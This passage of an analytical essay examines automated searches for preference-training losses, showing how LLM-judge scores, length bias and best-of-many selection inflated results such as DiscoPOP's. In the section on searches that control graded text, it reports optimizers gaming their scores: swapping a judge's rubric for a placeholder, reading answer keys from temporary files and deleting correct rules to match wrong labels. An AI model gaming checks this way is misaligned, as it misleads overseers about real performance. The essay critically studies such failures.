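A search that kept the setting with the highest raw win rate would choose the one with the longest answers, which has the lowest length-controlled win rate of the five. The differences are small enough that they may be partly noise, and all five settings come from one sweep. But choosing the highest score can produce this result without giving the loss or the search program any information about the judge's preference.

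Wu and colleagues report a clearer example. Contrastive preference optimization (CPO) sometimes scored higher than RePO on Arena-Hard, which they attribute to CPO's answers being about 50% longer. Neither Arena-Hard nor MT-Bench corrects for length. On Mistral 7B, CPO had the best Arena-Hard score of any loss, 23.8% against RePO's 20.3%, but RePO led 30.4% to 26.2% on AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate.

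### The length premium in the 2024 search

Lu and colleagues' published AlpacaEval results allow a rough test of whether their search rewarded length. The raw win rate minus the length-controlled win rate is the length premium, the part of a model's success that AlpacaEval's regression attributes to length. The premium depends on both how much longer the answers are and how strongly the judge responds to length. The table uses win rates against the reference model.

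| Loss | Origin | MT-Bench score | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled (%) | Length premium (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | hand-designed | 7.888 | 78.72 | 63.34 | 15.4 |
| DPO, Hugging Face's model | hand-designed | 7.810 | 75.75 | 59.88 | 15.9 |
| SLiC | hand-designed | 7.881 | 75.05 | 59.67 | 15.4 |
| KTO | hand-designed | 7.603 | 78.81 | 62.76 | 16.1 |
| DBAQL | discovered | 7.978 | 72.06 | 54.40 | 17.7 |
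| AQL | discovered | 7.953 | 76.34 | 60.94 | 15.4 |
| PADLL | discovered | 7.941 | 81.10 | 64.14 | 17.0 |
| AQFL | discovered | 7.931 | 79.32 | 64.41 | 14.9 |
| CELL | discovered | 7.925 | 71.75 | 57.48 | 14.3 |
| DiscoPOP | discovered | 7.916 | 79.27 | 65.18 | 14.1 |
| PFL | discovered | 7.900 | 68.27 | 56.14 | 12.1 |

All eleven models have a large premium, so preference training with each of these losses apparently made answers longer than the reference model's. The premium averages 15.1 points for the discovered losses and 15.7 for the hand-designed ones, a difference much smaller than the spread among the discovered losses. The search therefore did not, on the whole, produce losses that rely more on length than DPO does. PFL, which gives extra weight to pairs whose chosen answer is less probable, has the smallest premium.

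Percentage points can mislead here because a win rate of 80% has less room to rise than one of 70%. In log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses, the average premium is 0.71 for the discovered losses and 0.75 for the hand-designed ones, which leads to the same conclusion. Against GPT-4, the length correction raises every model's win rate, probably because the models' answers were shorter than GPT-4's. The increase is again similar for the two groups, at 1.0 to 2.7 points for the hand-designed losses and 0.7 to 2.5 for the discovered ones.

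The method can detect a loss that relies on length. In Wu and colleagues' results, the raw win rate minus the length-controlled win rate is higher for CPO than for any other loss in three of the four set-ups. On Llama 3, this difference is +4.8 points for CPO and −5.8 for SimPO.

Among the seven discovered losses, however, ranking by length premium gives the same order as ranking by MT-Bench score, except that AQL and PADLL swap places. Two unrelated rankings of seven items would agree this closely only about once in 700 tries. One explanation is that, among the strongest candidates, MT-Bench gave higher grades to models that wrote longer answers. DBAQL, the search's top scorer, has the largest length premium and the lowest length-controlled win rate of all eleven models.

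This pattern calls for caution because nobody predicted it before looking at the numbers, and a table with several columns can contain many patterns. In log-odds, the rank correlation falls from 0.96 to 0.79. The hand-designed losses don't fit the pattern, since KTO has the lowest MT-Bench score and a higher premium than most. Across all eleven models, the correlation is only 0.17. The lengths of the MT-Bench answers would help settle the matter by showing whether the models with higher grades wrote more in the test that chose the winners.

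The AlpacaEval results can't isolate the effect of style, because the length correction leaves almost all of it in the score. A researcher with the models' answers could count the headings, lists and bold type for each loss and compare the counts with DPO's.

### Searches that control the graded text

A preference loss affects a judge's scores only through thousands of small changes to a model's parameters. Other automated searches choose the text or the instructions directly, which gives them many more ways to exploit a judge.

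Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, studied an agent that chooses among 11 instructions for answering a question, such as working step by step. A judge compares each answer with one written under a fixed instruction. A win makes the agent more likely to use the same instruction again, and a defeat makes it less likely. Like a loss-function search, the agent receives only the outcome, not the judge's reasons.

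The step-by-step instruction received 48.4% of the weight, while equal weighting would have given each instruction 9.1%. It also produced the longest answers. In a comparison of six instructions, the rank correlation between average answer length and weight was 0.89, but across the 60 individual answers it was only 0.22 and not statistically significant, so length may be only part of what the judge rewarded. In a separate test where the judge and the agent were the same model, the instructions' win rates differed from their accuracy by about 31 percentage points on average, so winning was a poor guide to correctness.

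Liu mainly measured how far preferences learned on one kind of task changed the agent's final choices on another, with zero meaning no effect. Four of eight conditions showed strong effects and four showed almost none. With GPT-4o as the judge, the average effect was 1.18 in May 2026 and exactly zero in all eight repetitions in June. Liu attributes the change to an unannounced model update, but exact zeros could also come from a fault in the June run. A new run on 27 June, through a different service, gave a strong effect again. The audit has one author and 16 tasks, so it is better evidence that such measurements can be unstable than of how much a judge usually shapes an agent.

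*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes loops in which a language model rewrote prompts to raise a judged score. The loops ran for months on contract analysis, legal compliance and code review. This report also has a single author. Its test suites had 9 to 100 cases and its pass rates came from single runs, though repeating an unchanged suite usually changed the result by at most one case.

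In one prototype, a judge rated the quality of code from 1 to 5, and an optimizer rewrote the judge's instructions to bring the ratings closer to those of human experts. The optimizer replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without ratings, and the evaluation program recorded each missing rating as a 3. Since a constant 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's scattered 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the program adopted the placeholder as an improvement.

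In other cases, agents found answer keys in temporary files and got perfect scores, and a reported pass rate of 100% was actually 68%. One optimizer deleted correct compliance rules to make its output match a wrong label in the reference data. Wahi concludes that a search moves towards the errors in its score rather than averaging them out.

The loss search had far fewer openings of this kind, since the judge graded nothing until a full training run with each loss was complete. The closest parallel in the published log is the score with one missing grade. If the benchmark drops grades that it can't read, a model would score slightly higher when its worst answers lead the judge to give unreadable grades. That loss scored only 7.60, so any such gain made no difference to the search.

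## What happened when the winning losses were tested elsewhere?

A loss that scores highest in a search because of luck or the judge's bias should do worse on new questions or under a different kind of score. Lu and colleagues tested the seven published losses on AlpacaEval 2.0, summaries of Reddit posts, and film reviews written by a small model. GPT-4 received none of these results during the search. Sakana AI said the team wanted to make sure it had not overfitted to MT-Bench. Some of the losses held up, but the one that won the search did not, although Sakana AI concluded that the results "generally hold up".

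### AlpacaEval: new questions, same training

For AlpacaEval, the models were trained on the same preference pairs as in the search, with the same reference model and β of 0.05. The team probably reused models it had already trained. The test therefore changed the questions, the answers, the version of GPT-4 used as judge and the form of its verdict, but not the training.

The table gives length-controlled win rates, with each discovered loss's rank among the seven in brackets.

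| Loss | MT-Bench score | Against the reference model (%) | Against GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBAQL | 7.978 (1) | 54.40 (7) | 11.41 (6) |
| AQL | 7.953 (2) | 60.94 (4) | 13.63 (4) |
| PADLL | 7.941 (3) | 64.14 (3) | 14.89 (2) |
| AQFL | 7.931 (4) | 64.41 (2) | 15.55 (1) |
| CELL | 7.925 (5) | 57.48 (5) | 12.26 (5) |
| DiscoPOP | 7.916 (6) | 65.18 (1) | 14.78 (3) |
| PFL | 7.900 (7) | 56.14 (6) | 10.67 (7) |
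| DPO, from the search team | 7.888 | 63.34 | 12.81 |
| DPO, from Hugging Face | 7.810 | 59.88 | 14.73 |

DBAQL, which won the search, came last of the eleven models against the reference model, 8.94 points behind the search team's DPO. DiscoPOP came first, although it had ranked sixth of the seven discovered losses on MT-Bench. All seven had beaten DPO on MT-Bench, but only three beat the search team's DPO in this test, and DBAQL, CELL and PFL did worse than every hand-designed loss. The seven discovered losses averaged 60.4%, and the four hand-designed losses averaged 61.4%.

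The bar chart on the paper's opening pages makes the discovered losses look better than the full results do. It plots length-controlled win rates against the reference model for DPO, SLiC, KTO and four of the discovered losses, but omits the other three, DBAQL, CELL and PFL. Lu and colleagues report the full results later in the paper, but a reader who stops at the chart would think that most discovered losses beat DPO.

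DiscoPOP's lead over DPO is small. The paper's introduction reports a raw win rate against GPT-4 of 13.21% for DiscoPOP and 11.23% for DPO, a difference of 1.98 points with a standard error of 1.41. DiscoPOP's lead over Hugging Face's DPO model is 1.22 points on the same measure and only 0.05 points on the length-controlled win rate.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that DiscoPOP, PADLL and AQFL do not differ significantly except in length-controlled win rate against the reference model, where DiscoPOP is best. But its lead over AQFL on that measure is 0.77 points with a standard error of 0.47, which is not significant by the usual threshold. The standard errors also leave out variation between training runs, which produced a 3.46-point difference between two models trained with the same DPO loss.

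### Is DBAQL really worse than DPO?

DBAQL's formula gives reason to doubt that the 8.94-point deficit is a real difference, although it is more than twice the gap between the two DPO models. The logistic part of the loss gets a weight of σ(v) and the exponential part gets the rest, where v is the variance of ρ across a batch of two pairs. If the two values of ρ differ by a little over 3, v is about 5 and the logistic part gets more than 99% of the weight. The loss is then nearly the DPO loss with β raised from 0.05 to 0.056.

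Values of ρ start at zero but can easily reach the tens, so DBAQL was probably close to plain DPO for most of its training. Yet it scored highest of about a hundred candidates on MT-Bench and lowest of eleven on AlpacaEval. Its first few updates differ from DPO's because the two parts have equal weight while every ρ is zero, and these small differences might grow. A simpler explanation is that AlpacaEval scores vary more between training runs than the two DPO models' scores indicate. If DBAQL counts as a third DPO run, the three scores have a standard deviation of 4.5 points, compared with 4.4 for the seven discovered losses.

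If that is right, noise could account for the whole spread in the AlpacaEval results, including DBAQL's collapse and DiscoPOP's win. It would also mean that DBAQL, which the search ranked first, was very close to the loss the search started from.

### Rank correlations

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. For n items it is

1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. It is 1 when the rankings are identical, −1 when one reverses the other and about 0 when they are unrelated. For the seven losses, MT-Bench and the length-controlled win rate against the reference model give Σd² = 70 and a correlation of −0.25. With the win rate against GPT-4, Σd² is 48 and the correlation is +0.14. Raw win rates give +0.32 against either baseline.

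These figures are very imprecise. With seven items, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be significant, and an approximate 95% interval around −0.25 runs from −0.84 to +0.62. DBAQL and DiscoPOP account for 61 of the total of 70 in squared rank differences. Without DBAQL, the correlation is +0.20. The data therefore can't show whether a higher MT-Bench grade within this group goes with a better or a worse AlpacaEval result.

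They also don't show that MT-Bench is uninformative in general, because Lu and colleagues had already picked these seven losses for their high scores, and such selection weakens a correlation. In the earlier example, the candidates' true quality has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the noise has one of 0.09, so score and true quality would have a correlation of 0.49 across all hundred candidates. The shrinkage factor is 0.24, so each extra 0.1 of score predicts only 0.024 of extra quality, and true quality varies around that prediction with a standard deviation of 0.044. The scores of the seven losses have a standard deviation of only 0.026, so their predicted qualities have one of only 0.006, and the expected correlation falls to 0.14. Even if the standard deviation of the candidates' true quality were four times as large, the expected correlation would be only about 0.25. AlpacaEval's own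 noise would lower both figures further, so we should expect a correlation near zero even if MT-Bench is a moderately good score.

### What MT-Bench does catch

The score is much better at detecting broken losses. One candidate in the run log, a label-smoothing loss, scored 6.425, which is 234 grade points below DPO and about sixteen times the estimated noise. Label smoothing normally trains a classifier towards a target slightly below certainty, such as 0.9 instead of 1, but GPT-4's code averaged two classification losses with targets of 0.9 and 0. The average is lowest when the model predicts a 45% chance that a rater prefers the chosen answer, which corresponds to ρ ≈ −4. The loss therefore trained the model to favour the rejected answers slightly and stay there.

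This code passed the unit tests because it returned one number per pair, as required. The judge's grade exposed the fault, but GPT-4 misdiagnosed it, writing that label smoothing might not suit this kind of training. Two other candidates in the log, which scored 7.33 and 7.52, also fell far enough behind DPO that noise probably doesn't explain the gap.

Lu and colleagues tested no low-scoring candidates on the held-out tasks, so the correlation across the full range of scores is unknown. Their results for the hand-designed KTO loss suggest that even fairly large gaps in MT-Bench score can be unreliable. KTO scored 7.603 on MT-Bench, about 46 grade points below DPO and lower than any other published loss, so a search that ranked losses by MT-Bench would have discarded it. On AlpacaEval, however, it beat the search team's DPO on three of the four win rates and trailed by 0.58 points on the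 other.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

For the second task, Lu and colleagues trained again from the same reference model, using about 8,000 pairs of summaries. These were a tenth of a public dataset in which people had marked the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. The other settings, including β, stayed the same. A GPT-4 judge then compared the new models' summaries of 694 posts with the summaries people had preferred and with the reference model's own.

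| Loss | Against human-preferred summaries, raw (%) | Length-controlled (%) | Against the reference model, raw (%) | Length-controlled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 88.27 | 82.82 | 54.38 | 54.64 |
| DiscoPOP | 87.63 | 81.88 | 53.46 | 55.10 |
| KTO | 85.34 | 80.26 | 51.15 | 50.0 |
| DBAQL | 84.71 | 78.68 | 52.55 | 55.14 |
| AQFL | 85.03 | 76.23 | 49.56 | 50.38 |
| PADLL | 88.54 | 76.13 | 55.34 | 55.64 |
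| CELL | 86.33 | 73.72 | 50.35 | 51.90 |
| PFL | 79.84 | 69.23 | 44.12 | 44.57 |
| AQL | 81.87 | 68.89 | 46.00 | 50.0 |
| SLiC | 83.02 | 63.41 | 53.03 | 54.11 |

DPO has the best length-controlled win rate against the human-preferred summaries, and PADLL is best on the other three measures. DiscoPOP trails DPO on three of the four measures and is ahead on the fourth, but all of these differences are smaller than one point, so the two are effectively tied. The paper's text fairly describes DiscoPOP as slightly below the top performers, although the abstract refers to "successful transfer to held-out tasks".

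This test could show that AQL and PFL made the summaries worse than before training, but it couldn't rank the leading losses. The best preference-trained model won only 55.34% of its comparisons with the reference model, which would win half against a copy of itself. Standard errors on the raw win rates against the reference model were about 1.5 points. The judge also preferred nearly every model's summaries to the human ones by a wide margin, so the reference model would presumably have beaten the human summaries too.

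The length-controlled win rates are also questionable. The correction lowers DPO's win rate by 5.4 points and SLiC's by 19.6, so the length-controlled ranking depends heavily on the regression. KTO and AQL both have a length-controlled win rate of exactly 50.0% against the reference model, although their raw win rates are 51.15% and 46.00%. Two different models are unlikely to both score exactly 50.0%. The regression's penalty may have forced its remaining terms to zero, in which case the 50.0% carries no information.

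DBAQL came last on AlpacaEval but second of the seven discovered losses on the length-controlled comparison with human summaries. AQFL was first or second on both length-controlled AlpacaEval measures, but its summaries won slightly less than half of their raw comparisons with the reference model's. The correlation between MT-Bench and the length-controlled win rate against human summaries is 0.04. Results on the two held-out tasks are more closely related to each other. The rank correlation between the seven losses' raw win rates against the reference model on these tasks is 0.61, mostly because PADLL and DiscoPOP did well on both and PFL did badly. With only seven losses, this correlation is not statistically significant.

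### Film reviews and the choice of β

The third task used a sentiment classifier instead of a language-model judge to score the output. Lu and colleagues took GPT-2, a small model from 2019 already trained on IMDb film reviews, and trained it on preference pairs to write positive ones. The trained model received the first two to eight tokens of a review and continued it for up to 60 tokens. The team also measured how far the model had drifted from the reference model. A good loss gets a high sentiment score with little drift.

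This was also the only test in which β varied, over nine values from 0.01 to 5. At 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1, DiscoPOP got more positive reviews than DPO with less drift. At 0.5 and 1, both losses scored lower, although DiscoPOP generally stayed ahead. DiscoPOP had only a slight advantage when compared with SLiC, PADLL and AQFL as well as DPO, and Lu and colleagues claim it only for β values of 0.05 and 0.1. Each figure is the average of ten rounds of generated text, which reduces the noise from sampling but not from training.

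The published comparison of DiscoPOP with DPO covers only six values of β, from 0.025 to 1. DiscoPOP failed outside that range. At β = 0.01, the model got stuck writing mostly negative reviews and scored about 0.15, while successful models scored above 0.86. At 2.5 and 5, the loss spiked, and the model then produced invalid numbers instead of text.

One possible explanation is the bump in DiscoPOP's curve, where training pushes ρ down. The formula used in this test depends on ρ only through βρ, so the bump widens or narrows as β changes.

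| β | Values of ρ where training pushes the wrong way | Strength of the wrong-way push at ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −11.9 to 7.2 | 0.008 |
| 0.05 | −2.4 to 1.4 | 0.039 |
| 0.25 | −0.47 to 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 2.5 | −0.05 to 0.03 | 1.96 |

At ρ = 0, where every pair starts, the push is about 1.6 times as strong as DPO's push in the right direction. At β = 0.05 a pair has to get past ρ = 1.4, and ordinary updates are presumably large enough to carry most pairs past it. At β = 0.01 the threshold is 7.2, and a model that moves the other way settles at about −12, where it prefers the rejected answers. This fits the negative reviews, and Lu and colleagues suspected the same thing. At β = 2.5 the bump is too narrow to trap anything, but the push inside it is fifty times as strong as at 0.05. Lu and colleagues suggest that these large gradients caused the collapse and that capping them might prevent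 it.

In GPT-4's original code for this loss, the mixing weight was σ(ρ), without β. Lu and colleagues changed it to σ(βρ/τ), with τ = 0.05, because they wanted β to control only the drift from the reference model. The two versions are identical only at β = 0.05, the one value the search used. GPT-4's version pushes the wrong way at ρ = 0 only when β is below about 0.10, whereas the corrected version does so at every β. GPT-4's version would have a different problem when β is above 1, because it then grows exponentially for pairs with negative ρ. Four other discovered losses needed similar repairs, and PFL's original code contained no β. The film-review results at β values other than 0.05 therefore come from a loss that people modified after the search.

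Fixing β also limits the other two tests, because DPO and DiscoPOP may each perform best at a different value. A developer who uses DiscoPOP on a chatbot with another β has only the GPT-2 results as a guide.

Lu and colleagues also used the film-review data to ask whether the bump is useful. After training, 1.35% of the pairs were inside it. A separate scoring model rated the two reviews in these pairs 0.98 points apart on average, compared with 3.9 points for all other pairs. Lu and colleagues concluded that the bump may catch noisy or mislabelled pairs and so keep them from misleading the model.

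The published breakdown contains an error that weakens this. It lists an average difference of 1.14 for the 92.43% of pairs above the bump and 4.09 for the 6.22% below it, but together those groups would average about 1.3, not 3.9. Swapping the two values gives 3.9, so the labels are probably the wrong way round. If so, pairs below the bump, which the model had ordered wrongly, were nearly as close in quality as those inside it. Under any loss, a model will tend to leave pairs of similar reviews near ρ = 0, because the two answers differ little. Showing that the bump is responsible would require the same analysis for DPO.

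### How held-out were the tests?

The proposer never saw the results of the three tasks, but the people who chose which loss to publicise did. Lu and colleagues named the loss DiscoPOP only after the tests, and Sakana AI's account attributes the choice of loss to good results across numerous benchmarks, datasets and base models. The tests used two base models, Gemma and GPT-2. AlpacaEval therefore became a second selection step. DiscoPOP's score there is the best of seven, so it needs the same kind of correction as the best of a hundred on MT-Bench.

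The two DPO models give a rough idea of the size of that correction. Their length-controlled win rates against the reference model average 61.6%, and the gap between them implies a standard deviation of about 2.4 points for a single run. The best of seven equally good candidates is expected to score 1.35 standard deviations above average, so the best of seven retrained DPO models should reach about 64.9%. DiscoPOP scored 65.18%. One pair of runs is a very weak basis for estimating noise, but it is enough to show that DiscoPOP could have come first without being a better loss.

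If the team had committed in advance to testing whichever loss won the search, it would have tested DBAQL and reported a heavy defeat on AlpacaEval. If it had chosen the loss that did better on more measures, it would have favored PADLL over DiscoPOP. PADLL beat DiscoPOP on MT-Bench, on three of the four AlpacaEval win rates and on three of the four summary win rates. It also beat DPO on eight of these nine measures, while DiscoPOP beat DPO on six. The nine measures overlap a good deal, so eight out of nine is weaker evidence than it sounds. PADLL is also the least unusual of the seven losses, since it only reweights the DPO loss. The stated reasons for preferring DiscoPOP include its unusual shape, which makes it a more interesting discovery but not a better loss.

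On two of the three tasks, the judge came from the same family as the judge in the search, so those tasks can't rule out a shared bias. A habit that earns an answer a higher grade from GPT-4 may also be favored by GPT-4 Turbo when it compares two answers. The losses ranked differently on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, so the two scores do not simply repeat each other, but noise can reorder losses even when the judges share every bias.

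In one more check without a judge, Lu and colleagues recorded how often, during training, a model gave the higher implicit reward to the chosen answer on preference pairs kept out of training. DiscoPOP was the least accurate of the four losses they plotted (DPO, SLiC, PADLL and DiscoPOP). They took this as a sign that such accuracy is a poor guide to MT-Bench scores. Rafailov and colleagues' finding that it has almost no relationship to win rates supports them, so this result is weak evidence against DiscoPOP.

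### Tests by other groups

Lu and colleagues published their code, losses and trained models, and Hugging Face has built DiscoPOP into TRL, a widely used training library, where users can select it by changing one setting. The documentation page, *DPO Trainer*, states that DiscoPOP outperformed other losses on film reviews, Reddit summaries and AlpacaEval. This is wrong for the summaries, where DPO or PADLL came first on every measure. The page shows that the loss's reputation has spread, but it contains no new test.

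Independent tests are hard to find, and there may be none. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) discusses DiscoPOP as closely related work but does not retest it. The paper contrasts DiscoPOP, which came from a search scored directly on the final task, with its own method, which tunes a loss on MuJoCo, a set of simulated robot-control problems, and then transfers it to language models. This difference bears on overfitting. In 2026, Sun compared a new loss on AlpacaEval 2.0 with established losses including DPO, SimPO and a variant called AlphaDPO, but not with DiscoPOP, which was a natural candidate because its headline result was on the same benchmark.

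Without replications, the claim rests on one trained model per task from the team that found the loss, though this is not evidence that DiscoPOP fails. A proper comparison would be feasible. If single runs vary by 2.4 points, detecting a true lead of 1.84 points on AlpacaEval 80% of the time would take about 28 training runs with each loss. At four processor-hours a run, training would take roughly 220 processor-hours, a little over half of what the original search used for training. The cost of the judge would be extra.

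## What changes when the score does not come from a judge?

DBAQL's fall from first place on MT-Bench to last on AlpacaEval could come from the judge's biases, from noise, or from picking the best of about a hundred scores, and the published results can't separate these causes. Searches that score candidates without a judge help because, if the same fault appears in them, a judge isn't needed to explain it.

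*Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* evolves preference losses on a simulated robot whose reward is known exactly. *AutoPref* scores losses by the cost of the routes and schedules that the trained networks find. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches for better versions of GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and scores them on maths problems with known answers. *EvoRank* scores ranking systems on records of hotel searches. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), language models grade some benchmarks and fixed rules score others.

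| Search | Score | Candidates | Test outside the search | Result of that test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Meta-Learning Objectives* | simulator reward | 256 in each of 256 generations | other simulated datasets, then language models | mostly held in the simulator, poor on language models |
| *AutoPref* | cost of the solution | not given in the main text | two new problem sizes for each of four tasks | lower cost than hand-designed rivals in all eight |
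| Xia and colleagues | correct maths answers | 63 variants | none | none |
| *EvoRank*, losses only | ranking quality | not given | about 60,000 new queries | gains almost vanished |
| *EvoRank*, whole pipelines | ranking quality | 50 in each of three runs | the same new queries | about 70% of the gains survived |
| Chen and colleagues | alignment benchmarks, partly judged | about 150 per problem | one hidden benchmark per problem | better than the untrained model on all ten |

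### Gains that held

In the simulator study, a four-legged robot that can already walk has to learn to walk without using one of its legs. It starts with a reward of 1,700 on the new task, while a robot trained directly on that task earns 3,900. The researchers recorded 1,280 pairs of runs by these two robots. A rule based on the true rewards and the Bradley–Terry model picked the preferred run in each pair. To imitate flawed human data, they also made versions with 10% or 30% of the preferences flipped, and a mixed-quality version in which both runs in a pair often came from the same robot.

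Small neural networks define the loss, and the search adjusts their weights. In each generation, it makes 256 slightly altered copies of the loss, trains an agent with each and measures the agent's average reward over 100 simulated runs. It then moves the weights in the direction that raised the reward on average. A full search trains 65,536 agents, and one that scores well by chance has little effect on the outcome. In the 2024 search, by contrast, a single grade that was too high by chance could make a loss the winner.

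The table compares existing methods with the loss that the search found on the data with 30% of the preferences flipped. Each figure is the average reward of 25 trained agents with its standard error.

| | Clean preferences | 10% flipped | 30% flipped | Mixed quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3,528 ± 58 | 3,082 ± 80 | 1,519 ± 140 | 2,766 ± 89 |
| Best existing method | 3,683 ± 78 | 3,192 ± 76 | 2,049 ± 33 | 3,117 ± 185 |
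| Discovered loss | 3,931 ± 69 | 3,834 ± 82 | 3,417 ± 82 | 3,244 ± 55 |

With 30% flipped, the discovered loss leads by 1,368 points. A standard error of 82 over 25 agents implies a standard deviation of about 410 between single agents, so the lead is more than three times that standard deviation. DBAQL's lead on MT-Bench was about equal to the noise of one run. The discovered loss also leads on clean data and with 10% flipped, although the search used neither dataset. On mixed-quality data, its lead is smaller than the standard error of the difference. The researchers tuned the existing methods separately for each dataset but kept the discovered loss's settings fixed, which makes the comparison strict.

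An exact reward didn't make every discovered loss robust. One loss from the mixed-quality search matched the best existing method on its own data, scoring 3,153, but scored −3,967 when 30% of the preferences were flipped.

AutoPref's score is equally exact. A neural network builds several solutions to a routing or scheduling problem, and the lower-cost solution in each pair is preferred. A language model writes a loss for single pairs, then keeps that loss fixed and writes a rule for weighting the pairs. Each candidate is used to train a network briefly from a random start and again from a partly trained one. Its score is the average reduction in cost compared with PO4COPs, an existing hand-designed objective.

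Before any training, AutoPref also checks that a candidate pushes pairs in the right direction. DiscoPOP would probably fail this check because of its bump, and so would the label-smoothing loss that scored 6.425 in the 2024 run log.

After the search, the researchers froze each objective and fully trained new networks at the problem size used in the search and at two others. The table shows the reduction in cost compared with the best of three hand-designed alternatives, calculated from the published costs.

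| Task | Size used in the search | Smaller size | Larger size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | 0.07% | 0.12% | 1.13% |
| Vehicle routing | 0.21% | 0.31% | 3.33% |
| Flow-shop scheduling | 0.21% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Job-shop scheduling | 0.44% | 0.99% | 0.06% |

On the two routing tasks, the gains are larger at the new sizes than at the search size, whereas luck would make them smaller. The scheduling gains are less convincing. Three of the four gains on flow-shop and job-shop problems at new sizes are below 0.1%, and the published costs don't include any measure of variation between training runs. At the largest flow-shop size, three other methods have the same average cost, 804.38, and the discovered objective has 804.16, so this test barely distinguishes the methods.

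Each task also got its own objective, and the main results don't include any objective found on one task and tested on another.

### Five more maths problems

GRPO has a model write a group of answers to each problem and gives each answer a reward. It subtracts the group's average reward, divides by the group's standard deviation and pushes the model toward answers with a positive result. Xia and colleagues, who used groups of eight, had Google's Gemini 3 Pro propose changes to this procedure. They used each variant to train a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model on 5,000 problems, then scored the variant by the model's weighted average over six benchmarks. The best of the 63 variants, VM-AV-GRPO, scored 52.5, against 47.8 for GRPO. The last column shows how much each benchmark contributes to that lead.

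| Benchmark | Weight | GRPO (%) | VM-AV-GRPO (%) | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.20 | 50.0 | 53.3 | +0.67 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.20 | 26.7 | 43.3 | +3.33 |
| AMC | 0.15 | 84.3 | 88.0 | +0.54 |
| MATH-500 | 0.15 | 72.4 | 73.6 | +0.18 |
| Minerva | 0.15 | 24.6 | 24.3 | −0.06 |
| OlympiadBench | 0.15 | 35.4 | 35.3 | −0.02 |

The AIME is an American school competition with 30 problems a year, so the rise in the AIME 2025 score from 26.7% to 43.3% means 13 problems solved instead of 8. Those five problems account for 72% of the lead, and the three larger benchmarks in the lower half of the table account for almost none of it.

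On the AIME and AMC benchmarks, a problem counts as solved if any of 32 attempts is right. A problem the model gets right in 2% of its attempts has about a 48% chance of counting as solved, so repeating the test could easily change the result. Suppose ten problems in each year's AIME have about a 50% chance of counting as solved and the rest always come out the same. The weighted score would then have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points from these problems alone, and the best of 64 equally good algorithms would lead the average by about 3.5 points. The number of such problems is a guess, and the calculation leaves out variation between training runs, but luck could account for much of a 4.6-point lead. One variant solved 12 of the AIME 2025 problems but scored 45.6 overall, worse than GRPO.

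Xia and colleagues label these results "held-out", and the models did not train on the benchmarks. But the weighted average also guided the search, so the results can't show whether the winner was selected partly by luck. The team doesn't report training the winner a second time or testing it on benchmarks outside the score.

The formulas give another reason for doubt. The search moved from GRPO through several versions to AV-GRPO, which scored 50.9, and then to VM-AV-GRPO. Xia and colleagues credit much of the progress to AV-GRPO's "analytic-variance scaling", which divides by √(mean of r² − (mean of r)²), where r is the reward. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, which is algebraically the same number. The version AV-GRPO was built from had switched to one standard deviation for a whole batch, so the change mostly restored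 GRPO's own scaling. AV-GRPO does differ from GRPO in a minimum value for the standard deviation, a stricter penalty for badly formatted answers and a weaker bonus for varied output. Those changes may have helped, but its 3.1-point lead over GRPO amounts to five AIME problems, two from 2024 and three from 2025.

The family tree of the variants gives a rough check on how informative the scores were. In each round, the search kept three algorithms as parents for new variants. Xia and colleagues compared 50 pairs of parents from the same round, and in 26 of them the lower-scoring parent's best descendant outscored the other's. They take this as support for keeping weak parents, since their descendants may do well. Scores that were mostly noise would produce the same result, because a parent's score would then not predict how well its descendants do.

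### When the differences are smaller than the noise

EvoRank ran the same kind of loop twice on one dataset, hotel searches on the travel site Expedia, and changed only what the language model could edit. The score was NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the hotels users clicked or booked appear near the top of the list. In the first campaign, the language model rewrote the training objective of LambdaMART, the standard ranking method, which also learns by comparing pairs of items. Scoring each candidate on about 1,600 queries took 5 to 40 seconds.

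Scores rose steadily during the search, but on about 60,000 new queries the final choices gained only 0.0004 to 0.0014. The best evolved objective beat its own starting point by 0.0002, well within chance (p = 0.76). Random search with the same budget did as well or better, and a LambdaMART model with ordinary tuning beat every evolved objective.

The gains shrank on new queries because the effects were small relative to the score's margin of error. Removing one component of an objective changed the score by 0.0005 to 0.008, usually by less than 0.005, while the 95% margin of error was 0.007 to 0.009. Scoring on 6,000 queries instead of 1,600 halved that margin and tripled the gain that survived on new queries. The winner's-curse formula also predicts an increase, but only a doubling when true differences are tiny, somewhat less than observed. No other change increased the gain on new queries.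 Expert knowledge in the prompt only made the search faster, and detailed feedback on each candidate made no measurable difference.

In the second campaign, the language model could also change the input features, the types of model and the way of combining them. The researchers first built one candidate by hand from published solutions and required a gain of at least 2.5 times the noise. It gained 0.013 and passed. Three runs of 50 steps, at about ten dollars per run, then found pipelines that beat the tuned LambdaMART on the new queries. The best pipeline led by 0.0057, with a 95% interval from 0.0041 to 0.0073. Each run kept 68% to 72% of its gain over the starting pipeline.

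A baseline can be unfair even when the score doesn't come from a judge. When the researchers trained on all 280,000 queries and retuned LambdaMART for that amount of data, it scored 0.4544, beating one of the discovered pipelines at 0.4490. Giving the pipeline the same tuned settings and dropping one of its three models raised its score to 0.4619.

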